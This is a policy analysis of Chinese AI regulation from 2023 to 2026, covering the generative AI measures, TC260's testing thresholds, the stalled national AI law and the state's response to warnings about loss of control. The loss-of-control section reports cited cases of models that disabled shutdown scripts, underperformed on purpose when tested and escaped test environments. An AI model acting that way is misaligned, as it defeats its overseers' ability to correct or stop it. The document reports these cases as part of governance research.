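The change in penalties was also smaller than it looks. The draft's top fine of 100,000 yuan was the most a ministry rule can normally set. The final text instead refers to the penalties in other laws, and the personal data law alone allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. Dropping the fine mattered mainly for conduct that no other law punishes, such as giving a wrong answer about history.

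The looser wording on accuracy was a concession, because nobody knew how to build a language model that never made false statements, and so no company could have complied with the draft. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that the party was willing to compromise on its internal security policy to stay competitive in AI. Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, warns that China's lenient approach could leave regulation so far behind the technology that accidents follow.

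### Did the published objections predict the final text?

The comment period ran until 10 May 2023, and much of the argument took place in public. Sun and Zeng describe several of the objections and add some of their own, which makes it possible to check them against the outcome:

| Objection | Who raised it | Result in July |
|---|---|---|
| Only services that can actually sway opinion should need a security assessment | A group of seven Chinese scholars | Adopted |
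| Nobody can guarantee the truth of data taken from the open internet or generated by computers | Industry representatives and lawyers | Adopted |
| "The public" is undefined, so private uses may be covered | Sun and Zeng | Largely resolved |
| Companies that build on open-source models cannot disclose or assess data they have never seen | Sun and Zeng | No exemption for open-source models |
| The company that offers the service carries risks created by the model's developer | Sun and Zeng | The service provider remains responsible |

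Neither the draft nor the objections to it would have been enough alone to predict the final rule. The CAC made changes in line with three of the five objections, but not those about open-source models and who bears responsibility. It also changed the fines, the retraining deadline and the clause on dependence. The best forecast would have been that the CAC would keep the draft's general duties but loosen them where several groups said compliance was impossible.

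The objections were mainly useful for showing which clauses were weak. They were a poorer guide to the new wording, except for the scholars' proposal on security assessments, which closely matches the final text. The objections are also not a random sample, because Sun and Zeng picked the ones they thought important and the CAC did not publish the comments it received.

The objections may also have had less influence than the match suggests. The CAC approved the rule internally on 23 May, only thirteen days after comments closed. Officials may have revised the text very quickly or heard the same complaints earlier in private. The final changes may also have come after that approval, when the six other bodies had to agree to sign. Two of these, the state planning commission and the science ministry, were new signatories with a stake in developing the industry.

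For a forecaster, who persuaded whom matters less than the fact that outsiders could read the objections in May, before the final text came out in July. Sheehan published his study of the April draft on 10 July, the day the ministers signed the final rule, and described the draft's demand for accuracy as "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots. He later added a note that the final rule was much less restrictive. He had also reported that scholars, companies and officials were discussing how to control content without crushing the industry. That debate was a better sign of what the final rule would be than the draft was.

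### How a draft standard became a condition for release

Article 17 of the final measures requires a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, but it does not say how a company should test a model. On 11 October 2023 TC260 published a draft standard, the basic security requirements for generative AI services, that filled this gap with numbers:

| What the company tests | Threshold |
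|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not usable if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must pass |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of all the data, of which 98% must pass |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, with 90% of answers passing |
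| Questions the model should refuse | It must refuse at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | It may refuse no more than 5% |

An item passes if it is free of the 31 risks in the standard's appendix, which include inciting subversion, ethnic discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The limit on refusals stops companies from passing the test with a model that avoids every political subject. The bank of questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, culture and history.

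The standard's thresholds are much looser than the April draft of the measures, which required all output to be accurate. A model can meet the standard with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. The standard lists factual inaccuracy as a risk only for services with high security needs, such as medical information and the control of critical infrastructure. An ordinary chatbot can therefore pass while inventing facts, as long as the inventions do not fall under another listed risk.

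TC260 issued the final version as a technical document, TC260-003, at the end of February 2024. The standards authorities then turned it into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, released on 25 April 2025 and effective from 1 November that year. Both versions kept the main thresholds. Anyone who read the October 2023 draft could therefore have known the central tests of the national standard 18 months before its release.

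All three versions are formally voluntary, but they affect companies through the filing process. Under the October draft, providers were to test themselves against each requirement and submit the results when they applied to launch a service. Provincial branches of the CAC ask applicants for a self-assessment report, their list of blocked keywords, their rules for labelling data and their test questions. These documents correspond closely to the standard's chapters. A company covered by Article 17 cannot lawfully open its chatbot to the public without completing the filing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it.

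This filing is separate from the algorithm registry, where an entry is not an approval to launch a model, so published figures often seem to conflict. CAICT's *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)*, written with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, counts 151 deep synthesis algorithms that the CAC had registered by November 2023. Of these, 100 were for generative AI, and 87% of those 100 came from companies in Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai.

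Regulators were approving models before they had a standard. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023, six weeks before TC260 published its draft standard. So the draft probably recorded, at least in part, what officials were already asking companies to show, which would be a good reason to trust it as a forecast of what they asked for later.

The research institutes had less influence on these tests than their publications suggest. In spring 2023 CAICT introduced what Sun and Zeng call China's first industry standards for assessing generative AI, drafted by more than 40 organisations, including Baidu and SenseTime. That November it complained that the country had too many rival rankings, that companies inflated their scores, and that one model placed tenth on one list and near the top of another. It also wrote that China had no separate standard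 for assessing large models. Yet the full Chinese text, CAICT's *大模型治理蓝皮报告（2023 年）* (2023), quotes the section of TC260's October draft on the sources of training data. CAICT wanted to run the tests, but companies had to satisfy the text written by TC260, which was working with the regulator.

This case is hard to score because a forecast of a binding rule with numerical tests for chatbots would have been wrong, yet a company would have been right to treat the October draft as binding. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) proposes recording a text's legal force separately from its detail, because voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute and still carry no penalty. That is sensible for comparing countries, but a forecast about China also needs to record whether a regulator asks for proof of compliance before it approves a product.

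### The 2023 blue paper as a forward test

CAICT's blue paper is a fairer test of institute papers than the 2022 white paper, because it came out after the generative AI measures and made many specific proposals. The last chapter covers everything from company compliance departments to aid for developing countries. The sample below leaves out appeals to companies, diplomatic goals and general aims such as balancing innovation with safety. It also leaves out duties that the July measures already contained, such as acting against users who break the law. Ten proposals remain that a Chinese authority could have turned into a rule by December 2026:

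| Proposal of November 2023 | Position by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unified labelling standards for AI-generated content | Binding measures and a mandatory standard, 2025 | Hit |
| Prompt reports of serious incidents | Binding for cybersecurity incidents from November 2025, but not specific to AI | Partial |
| Detailed rules on training data and data labelling | One general article in a 2024 State Council regulation, and recommended standards in 2025 | Partial |
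| Clear standards and procedures for evaluating models | Recommended standard, 2025 | Nonbinding only |
| A graded list of large models by risk | Risk grades in TC260's framework | Nonbinding only |
| A national AI law | No law | Miss |
| A copyright exception for text and data mining | No exception | Miss |
| Regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) in media, education and medicine | No national rule | Miss |
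| Qualification rules and yearly reviews for outside evaluators | No national rule | Miss |
| Reduced liability for companies with good compliance systems | No AI rule to this effect | Miss |

One proposal in ten became a specific binding rule within about three years, or three in ten if partial matches count. CAICT set no deadlines, so the three-year limit is this report's choice, and a longer one might improve the score. An obscure ministry notice could also change one of the marks near the bottom. Even so, a reader who treated the whole chapter as a list of coming rules would mostly have been wrong.

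The successful proposals, on labelling, incident reports and training data, all extended duties that companies already had by law, and the CAC helped lead each one. The AI law and the copyright exception, by contrast, needed the legislature to act. Approving outside evaluators would have required a new licensing system and helped institutes such as CAICT that sell evaluations. Reduced liability would have limited the regulators' discretion. A reader could have noticed all of this in November 2023 by asking who would have to act on each proposal and under what power.

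The two proposals that ended in nonbinding texts are harder to judge. The evaluation standard shapes what companies do before launch, so counting it as a failure would understate the blue paper's accuracy. But TC260 had published a draft of the standard a month earlier, so CAICT deserves little credit for foreseeing it.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling was the blue paper's only clearly correct prediction, and it also has the longest documentary record. Binding rules had required some labels on synthetic media since 2019. In August 2023 TC260 published a practical guide to the hidden marks and visible labels that the deep synthesis rule requires, including where a label should appear and how large it should be.

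CAICT found three weaknesses in this system. Hidden marks worked for images and video but were difficult to put into text. Each company used its own format, so one platform could not read another's marks. The marks often identified only the user, not the company whose model had produced the content. CAICT therefore recommended common standards, better tools for platforms to add and detect labels, and free labelling software developed with government support.

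The CAC published draft measures on labelling on 14 September 2024. It issued the final text with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator in March 2025, about 16 months after the blue paper. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which sets the technical format.

The measures address two of the three weaknesses directly. Providers must put their name or code and a content number in a file's metadata, the information stored with the content, in a format common to all companies. Social media and other platforms must check the metadata of what people upload. If it shows that AI made the content, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user reports using AI, the label says the content may be AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the platform finds signs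 of AI, the label says the content is suspected to be AI-generated.

Hidden marks in text remain a problem because metadata disappears when someone copies and pastes the text. The measures encourage but don't require digital watermarks in the content itself. They also allow a provider to give a user an unlabelled file on request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

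Companies' own policies were an early sign of some of these duties. According to the blue paper, the question-and-answer site Zhihu told users in April 2023 to declare AI-assisted posts or it would restrict their reach, and the video app Douyin and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu also published labelling rules. The 2025 measures require everyone who posts AI-generated content to declare it. Zhihu's notice came 23 months before the measures and seven months before the blue paper, but it was partly a response to the deep synthesis rule, which had taken effect in January 2023.

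A forecaster in November 2023 could have predicted stricter labelling from the existing rules and TC260's guide alone. The blue paper mainly added the idea that platforms should detect other companies' labels, which the deep synthesis rule had not required. The measures do not include the free labelling software that CAICT proposed.

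## Why did forecasts of a national AI law fail?

Others besides CAICT expected the national AI law that its 2023 blue paper proposed. In June 2023 the State Council put a draft of the law in its legislative plan, the yearly list of texts it means to work on. In July, Sheehan forecast a draft by the end of 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. On that timetable China would have had the law by mid-2026 at the latest. In November 2026 it had no such law, and the government had not published a draft.

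Sheehan hedged his forecast by noting that there were no firm deadlines. His broader prediction, that China would probably release the law "in the years ahead", may still come true. The part that gave a date was wrong, although it was based on an official plan.

### What the State Council and the legislature promised

The State Council drafts many Chinese statutes and sends them to the Standing Committee, and each body publishes its own legislative plan. According to Wang and colleagues, the State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law. But the State Council promised only to "prepare to submit" (预备提请) that draft, while it undertook to submit some other bills within the year.

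The legislature's five-year plan of September 2023, which needed the party leadership's approval, was even vaguer about an AI law. It lists 79 nearly ready bills in Category I and 51 projects in Category II, while Category III holds topics that may or may not lead to a law. AI moved up from Category III in the previous plan to Category I, but only in a closing paragraph that allows for unlisted bills in several broad areas, including "the healthy development of artificial intelligence". NPC Observer (2023) warned that this did not mean the legislature would definitely consider an AI law. However, similar wording in the previous plan had led to a fair number of bills on defence and national security.

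In August 2024 the science ministry confirmed that the law was still on the State Council's agenda, and in November Li Hongzhong, a vice chairman of the Standing Committee, said in Shanghai that AI needed a legal framework. The State Council's 2025 plan dropped the draft AI law and referred more generally to legislation on AI's healthy development.

The language was cautious again in March 2026. The Standing Committee's work report promised to "strengthen research" on AI legislation (CGTN, 2026). Three days later, Justice Minister He Rong promised regulations on airspace management that year, but promised only to speed up research on AI legislation, without giving a date (Xinhua, *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026).

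The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee both published their 2026 legislative plans on 11 May. The State Council's plan calls for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, and for laws and rules on important uses of AI and on shared inputs such as data, computing power and algorithms. In the Standing Committee's plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), AI is not among the 15 bills already under review or the 19 due for a first review. It comes at the end of the preparatory projects, after 22 laws with titles, including the telecoms law that CAICT had wanted in 2018. The plan lists AI there without a bill title, in the same phrase as tax, support for farming and online abuse. The bodies responsible are to step up research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule a review if circumstances allow.

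| Year | State Council | Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Prepare to submit a draft AI Law | AI's "healthy development" as an open area in the five-year plan |
| 2024 | Prepare to submit a draft AI Law | Projects on AI's healthy development, preparatory |
| 2025 | Legislation on AI's healthy development, with no named draft | No AI bill among those scheduled for review |
| 2026 | Speed up comprehensive legislation on AI's healthy development | Research and drafting, with a review if circumstances allow |

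The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, then made two statements that seemed to point to quicker progress. According to the headline of IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), a report on the agency's press conference of 31 July, the agency would speed up the AI Law, but the remarks in the article concern monitoring AI risks and dealing with the effects on jobs. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of one of the agency's departments, more explicitly promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation that would supply the main pillars of a legal system for AI, according to 覃建行's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) on the news site Caixin.

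Official statements about an AI law became more urgent but less specific between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 the State Council named a bill to be submitted to the legislature. In 2026 officials promised to work faster on legislation but gave no title, drafter or date. A forecaster who relied on the tone of these statements would have raised the odds of a law between 2025 and 2026, even though no bill was scheduled in any of the four years.

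### How often planned laws arrive

As a base rate, the previous two legislatures completed about 75% of the Category I projects and 25% of the Category II projects in their five-year legislative plans, according to NPC Observer. It counts a project as completed if the legislature reviewed a bill, whether or not the bill passed. The legislature whose term ended in March 2023 left 17 Category I projects (about a quarter) and 33 Category II projects (about 70%) unfinished.

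These figures cover five years, and Sheehan's window for a draft was about eighteen months. If projects finish at a steady rate, the chance that one with a five-year completion rate of *p* will finish in eighteen months is:

1 − (1 − p)^(1.5/5)

The base rate for a bill by the end of 2024 is about 34% for a Category I project and about 8% for a Category II project. Both figures are probably too high for the first part of a term, since drafting takes time. The AI law looked more like a Category II project, because the five-year legislative plan didn't list it by title and the State Council had promised only to prepare it. A forecaster who knew these rates would have put the chance of a bill by the end of 2024 at perhaps one in ten, or one in three on a generous estimate.

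By the same calculation, the chance that this legislature will review an AI bill before its term ends in March 2028 is roughly 7% at the Category II rate and 29% at the Category I rate. The planning agency's statements are a reason to raise these estimates, as is any tendency for legislatures to finish more of their planned bills late in a term. The chance that the law will also pass by then is lower.

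The State Council's yearly plans have a better record, at least in the one year for which there is a count. ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), a law firm article, found that only four of the 16 draft laws and seven of the 30 regulations in the 2025 plan were carried over to 2026. (The article attributes the plan to the legislature, but the projects are the State Council's.) If the rest were completed, about three in four were finished within roughly a year. The only entirely new law among the 16, on finance, was one of the four carried over, and an AI law would also be new. The others were amendments to existing laws.

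A count based on which projects reappear the next year can miss those that disappear unfinished. Such a count would have missed the AI law in 2025, because the State Council replaced the law's name with a vaguer phrase. The law was also not in the group of bills for submission that year, so the 75% rate did not apply to it.

Even an explicit party instruction does not guarantee a law. The Central Committee's 2014 decision on the rule of law required a law to promote the cultural industries. Officials published two drafts of that law in 2019. In 2023 the legislature moved the proposed law down from Category I to Category II.

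A published draft is still a better sign that a law is coming than a mention in a plan. When the legislature moved 17 unfinished projects up to Category I in 2023, drafts of 13 had already been released for public comment. The AI law had no such draft, only ones by scholars.

### What the expert drafts would require

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whose Institute of Law had written the 2005 draft on personal data, published the first full draft of an AI law on 15 August 2023. It came out ten weeks after the State Council's plan, so it was a response to official interest in a law, not an early sign of it. The academy's team released version 1.1 that September and version 2.0 in April 2024.

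Wang and colleagues describe this "model law" as centralised and precautionary. It would put high-risk activities on a "negative list" subject to strict oversight, while developers of everything else would only have to register. A new national AI authority would coordinate regulation. Developers, providers and users would have separate duties on safety, fairness and transparency, and companies that took active steps to comply could escape some liability. Version 2.0 added an expert ethics committee, duties for state bodies and platforms, and tax benefits for companies that invest in AI safety.

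A rival group of scholars released its own draft in March 2024, the one that CSET translated. It rejects the negative list and would let companies develop AI without prior approval. The strictest duties would apply only to "critical AI", systems with a major effect on infrastructure, individual rights or the interests of society. Developers and providers of critical AI would have to notify the authorities, assess risks and prepare for emergencies. If critical AI caused harm, the developer would be liable unless it proved it was not at fault. The ordinary fault rule would apply to other AI. The scholars also proposed AI insurance, separate rules for fields such as health care and self-driving cars, and a mechanism to coordinate existing regulators instead of a new authority.

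The two drafts differ on whether the state should approve high-risk AI in advance and on who should be in charge. Forecasters most needed answers to those questions, and two careful drafts with opposite answers were a sign that the government had not settled them. On 16 October 2026, Caixin reported a further proposal, from Zhejiang University, under a headline about how the law should draw boundaries for AI. Scholars were evidently still competing over the basic design more than three years after the State Council's first plan.

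### Parts that arrived by another route

Some of what the scholars wanted now exists in binding texts, though seldom in the form they proposed:

| Proposal | Draft | Binding counterpart by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior control of a negative list of AI activities | Academy | None |
| National AI authority | Academy | None |
| Registration of lower-risk AI | Academy | Algorithm registry, which is older than the draft |
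| Ethics committee of experts | Academy, version 2.0 | Ethics measures of 2026, which require committees inside organisations |
| Support for data and computing power | Rival scholars | AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law |
| Risk assessment for critical AI | Rival scholars | Security assessments for some services, such as large AI companions |
| Presumed fault for critical AI | Rival scholars | None |
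| AI insurance | Rival scholars | None |

The proposals in the table that have a counterpart in state policy are poor evidence of influence. The security assessments extend a 2018 CAC document, and the 2023 measures on generative AI already promoted data and computing power. The state has not adopted the new proposals, such as an AI authority and a presumption of fault. These are also the ones that need a statute, because they would change the powers of ministries or the rules of civil liability.

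### Rules for single fields first

Chinese scholars have since described the absence of a law as part of a deliberate sequence. Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the academy that wrote the model law, explained this view in a Legal Daily interview, 陈磊's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). According to Zhi, China makes rules for single fields first, responds quickly to specific problems, and will write a unified AI law when conditions are right.

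Zhi gives three reasons. Short, quickly made rules have already dealt with problems such as the abuse of facial recognition. Industries use AI in such different ways that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles. Court cases and local laws will also give national drafters experience to use later. Zhi says the right time for the unified law depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules work.

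Zhi's account fits what China has done since 2021, but it is hard to test as a forecast because none of the three conditions has a threshold and Zhi gives no date. The interview also contains a more testable hint. Over the next three to five years, Zhi wants the state to settle who owns and may trade data, divide liability among developers, providers and users, and move the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment from ministry rules to a higher legal rank. The State Council could do the last of these by issuing a regulation, without an AI law.

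Outsiders could have found the idea of legislating in stages earlier. Wang and colleagues recommended a phased approach in a paper from late 2024, citing a Chinese article from that July in which experts proposed one. The article appeared about ten months before the State Council's plan stopped naming the AI law. Yet Wang and colleagues also took the law's appearance in successive plans as proof of a "sustained commitment". A law that appears in plans year after year without advancing may equally be stuck, as the telecoms law shows.

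### Explanations for the delay

No official has said publicly why the draft never appeared, so the explanations rest on indirect evidence of uneven quality.

The most common explanation is fear of slowing the industry. The CAC loosened its generative AI rule in 2023 for much the same reason, and officials have since attached the words "healthy development" to nearly every mention of the law. Both groups of scholars also moved in industry's favor, the academy by adding tax benefits and its rivals by dropping prior approval. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told the Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem and needed to balance regulating AI with safeguarding it.

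But this explains the lack of a strict law better than the lack of any law. In April 2025 the Standing Committee passed a law to promote the private economy after three reviews in quick succession, skipping the customary public comment on the second draft. The China law specialist Jamie Horsley found that it "contains little new" in legal substance and saw its value as a political statement (quoted in Changhao 2025, *Year in Review*). The legislature could have passed a similar law for AI companies that imposed almost nothing on them. If it has chosen not to, leaders probably want an AI law to settle real questions, or see no need for a symbolic law when the State Council's AI Plus opinion already serves that purpose.

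Disputes between ministries are a plausible cause, but they are poorly documented. In 2023, Sheehan expected ministries to bargain over the law, and he listed two new bodies that would also have a say in technology or data policy: a party commission on science and technology and a national data administration. The academy's proposal for a single AI authority would take power from the CAC and others. Dai Xin of Peking University's law school argues in the same Legal Daily article that the law should focus on a framework for dividing decision-making powers, which is what ministries would fight over. The public statements have also come from several bodies, including the science ministry in 2024 and the justice ministry and the planning agency in 2026. All this is consistent with a dispute, but a cooperative project involving many ministries would produce much the same evidence.

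The best-supported explanation is that existing rules have made the law less urgent. Since the State Council first listed it, ministries have issued binding rules on generative AI, labelling, ethics reviews and AI companions, and the legislature has added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Each new rule removes one of the problems that might have forced a general law. Zhi points to the civil code, the criminal law and the data laws as a general framework already in force. Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng endorsed this approach at a press conference in 2026, praising legislation that makes a "small incision" and responds fast (环球网, *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, 2026). Sheehan, using the Cybersecurity Law as his model, read the same accumulation of rules as preparation for a general law.

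Zhi lists several gaps that existing rules still leave, including the legal use of training data and liability. These gaps suggest the government is postponing the law rather than abandoning it.

The legislature's workload may have added to the delay. Its 2026 plan schedules 34 bills for review, while in 2025 it passed six new laws and made major changes to 13, so an untitled preparatory project was likely to wait. Workload can't be the main cause, though, because the State Council could have issued a general AI regulation without the legislature. The Council made or revised regulations 165 times between 2021 and 2025, according to Wu, and none was a general regulation on AI.

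## Do warnings about loss of control lead to binding duties?

China has no general AI law, so a duty to keep advanced AI under human control would have to come from a ministry rule, a standard or the courts. In all three of its AI Safety Governance Frameworks, published in September 2024, 2025 and 2026, TC260 warned of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. Enough time has passed since the first framework to compare its recommendations with what the state did next.

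### From one sentence to an appendix

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warns in one sentence that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". TC260 listed this last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and upheaval in the social order. In the table of countermeasures at the end, the only technical measure for this risk is emergency controls for AI used in government, critical infrastructure and public safety. Those controls would do little about an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

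TC260's official English text gave foreign readers a firmer warning than the Chinese original gave Chinese officials. The English text states that "there is a risk" that AI could do these things. The Chinese text states only that "it is not ruled out", as translated by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media.

The 2025 framework made the scenario more dramatic by suggesting that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before gathering resources and copying itself, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TC260 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles. According to Sheehan and Singer, the framework says that people should keep the final decision at critical stages and that AI systems should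 have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote a Chinese explainer of the framework, considered its discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

In version 3.0, TC260 describes AI that has begun to improve itself, and warns that people might not be able to foresee and control how fast or in what direction it develops. A box in the chapter on risks cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 lists such behaviour among the inherent risks of models, along with false answers and hacking. A new appendix on managing the risks of AI agents takes up nine of the Chinese version's 48 pages.

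The term "loss of control" is still vague. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese literature. The Chinese word, 失控, can mean either that a machine stops following its rules or that people lose control of it. Version 1.0 also uses "loss of control" for failures in finance, energy or transport caused by misuse or outside attacks. A rule against such failures would be useful but would not show that the state had acted on the warning about power-seeking AI.

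### What became of the 2024 recommendations

One chapter of Version 1.0 lists ten governance measures, mostly for the state to carry out. TC260 chose them before anyone knew the outcome, so they are a fair sample for testing how well the document predicted state action. Two of the ten combine proposals that had different outcomes, so each is split in two, making twelve entries. Each mark below is based on the strongest relevant text as of December 2026, 27 months after Version 1.0.

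| Recommendation of September 2024 | Strongest text by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI output | CAC measures and a mandatory standard, 2025 | Binding |
| Improve ethics reviews of AI | AI ethics measures, March 2026 | Binding |
| Protect data in AI training and use | One article in a State Council regulation, 2024, and recommended standards, 2025 | Partly binding |
| Report incidents and prepare for emergencies | CAC measures on cybersecurity incidents, 2025, and a TC260 guide | Partly binding |
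| Grade AI systems by risk | Grading principles in frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Guidance |
| Secure the AI supply chain | AI Plus opinion, 2025 | Guidance |
| Train AI safety specialists | General talent policy in the AI Plus opinion | Guidance |
| Encourage industry self-regulation | Industry alliance's safety commitments, December 2024 | Guidance |
| Cooperate internationally | Global AI governance action plan, July 2025 | Guidance |
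| Register AI systems above a capacity threshold | None | Nothing |
| Identify public AI systems with digital certificates | None known | Nothing |
| Advance research on explainable AI | General support for AI research in the Cybersecurity Law | Nothing specific |

Two of the twelve recommendations became binding, and two more did so in part. The rate for CAICT's 2023 blue paper was one in ten, or three in ten counting partial matches, but the samples are too small for the difference to mean much.

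All four successes were already under way when the framework appeared on 9 September 2024. Ministries had issued general measures on ethics review in 2023, and the CAC had published a draft on reporting cybersecurity incidents in December of that year. The State Council had approved the data regulation on 30 August 2024. The CAC published its draft labelling measures five days after the framework. A lawyer who followed official drafts could have predicted most of these results without the framework.

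Sheehan and Singer have more faith in the frameworks, and expect China to turn them into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster than the United States does with comparable guidance. They point out that TC260 published a draft plan of supporting standards four months after version 1.0, and that standards on labelling AI content had taken effect by the following autumn. TC260 did work quickly, but labelling is a weak example because the CAC released its draft in the same week as the framework.

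Risk grading would be a better test of their view. TC260 introduced a grading system in version 2.0, based on how intelligent an AI system is, what it does and how widely people use it. Ten days later it invited organisations to help write a formal standard, and it wants sector regulators to adapt the grades to their fields. If a regulator attaches duties to the grades, the frameworks will have contributed something not already in an official draft.

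The registration proposal bears most directly on loss of control, because it would cover a powerful system whatever its owner used it for. TC260 recommended registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" passed a threshold, but did not suggest a number. China's existing filing duties depend on what a service does, such as whether it can sway public opinion, or on how many people use it, as with AI companions.

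Version 1.0 also recommends that developers test models in simulated environments, and that users in sensitive sectors keep AI under human control and be able to return quickly to manual methods. No general AI rule requires any of this.

### Emergency plans that left out loss of control

The recommendation on emergencies reached higher levels of the state than most others. In February 2025 the party leadership and the State Council issued a revised national emergency plan that included AI safety. Xi called for emergency management of AI that April, and in September TC260 published a practice guide on AI emergencies.

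The guide's contents show which emergencies the drafters had in mind. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, from a newsletter by a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, describes three types of incident:

- harmful or illegal content, including advice on hacking
- leaks, poisoning and tampering affecting data
- cyberattacks, such as changing a model or knocking its service offline

The guide has four levels of severity. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the next. Under the guide, companies should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models in real time and report significant incidents to regulators. The guide does not mention loss of control, although TC260 had published version 2.0, which added a principle on the subject, only a week earlier.

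Concordia AI argues that the same teams and reporting channels could one day handle more extreme risks. That is plausible, because a company that can withdraw a model quickly is better prepared for any kind of failure. But a team that has practised only for leaks and illegal content may not know what to do about a model that misleads the people monitoring it.

The guide is voluntary, but the CAC's measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, are binding and require network operators to report serious incidents. The duty could apply if an AI agent broke into another company's systems and caused serious damage. A developer would not have to report a model that deceived its testers, or one that tried to copy itself and failed.

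### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025 the legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. Concordia AI notes that the article is in the chapter on support and promotion and creates no new obligations for AI developers.

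The article matches several recommendations in version 1.0, but it addresses the state and imposes no duties on companies. Counting AI provisions in Chinese statutes would therefore overstate the response to TC260's warnings.

Article 20 may matter more later, because the CAC could cite it as the legal basis for a rule on AI safety. It would be a fairly weak basis, because an instruction to strengthen oversight does not specify what companies must do. The clause is a small sign that more rules are coming, but it gives almost no evidence about their content.

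### Guidelines on agents

AI agents are the area where concern about loss of control has come closest to producing a rule. Early in 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw attracted wide attention in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, said a good agent should be an "honest risk communicator" and not merely a flashy tool that can do everything. Cybersecurity firms published advice on using such agents safely.

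TC260 then published a 90-page study of agents, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. TC260 divided an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identified 11 threats. Most were near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but TC260 also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

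In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines. Under these, the Straits Times reports, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it, while users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities.

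Guidelines of this kind, like the 2021 ones on algorithms, do not bind companies, but foreign readers could easily overrate this text. Reuters wrote that the guidelines "require" developers to act. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists a joint framework by the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry, probably the same text, among national laws and regulations.

"Operational loss of control" also appears next to data poisoning and software flaws, which suggests that it means an agent deleting the wrong files or spending money without permission, rather than one seeking power. The remedies are useful in both cases, since a person who can stop an agent from emptying a bank account may also be able to stop it from copying itself.

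The guidelines came 20 months after version 1.0 first described uncontrollable AI and four months before version 3.0, which has an appendix on agents. TC260 therefore updated its framework after the regulator had acted, as it did with AI companions. By December 2026, no ministry rule devoted to agents was in force.

### What the courts add

In autumn 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI liability that attached a legal consequence to autonomy. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, a provider of software such as a chatbot is liable for harm its product causes only if the provider was at fault. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. The standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as robots.

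If an agent deletes a client's accounts while tidying a computer, a court using this approach would ask whether the provider had taken enough care. It would expect more care from the maker of an agent that acts alone than from the maker of a program that asks before each step. Lower courts generally follow an opinion, although it ranks below the Court's formal judicial interpretations, which judges can cite as law.

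This could give TC260's frameworks some indirect legal force. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is a benchmark that regulators may follow, though it is not mandatory (China Daily). Judges might also use it as a benchmark for what a careful developer would have done, though there is no known case of this.

Liability is also a limited safeguard against loss of control. A court acts after someone has suffered harm and sued, so the opinion does not oblige a developer to look for dangerous behaviour before releasing a model. Compensation is of little use if the harm is greater than any company could pay for.

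### No duty to test for dangerous capabilities

As of December 2026, no Chinese law or ministry rule required developers in general to test for or report dangerous capabilities in their models, such as the ability to copy themselves, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or help a user make a biological weapon.

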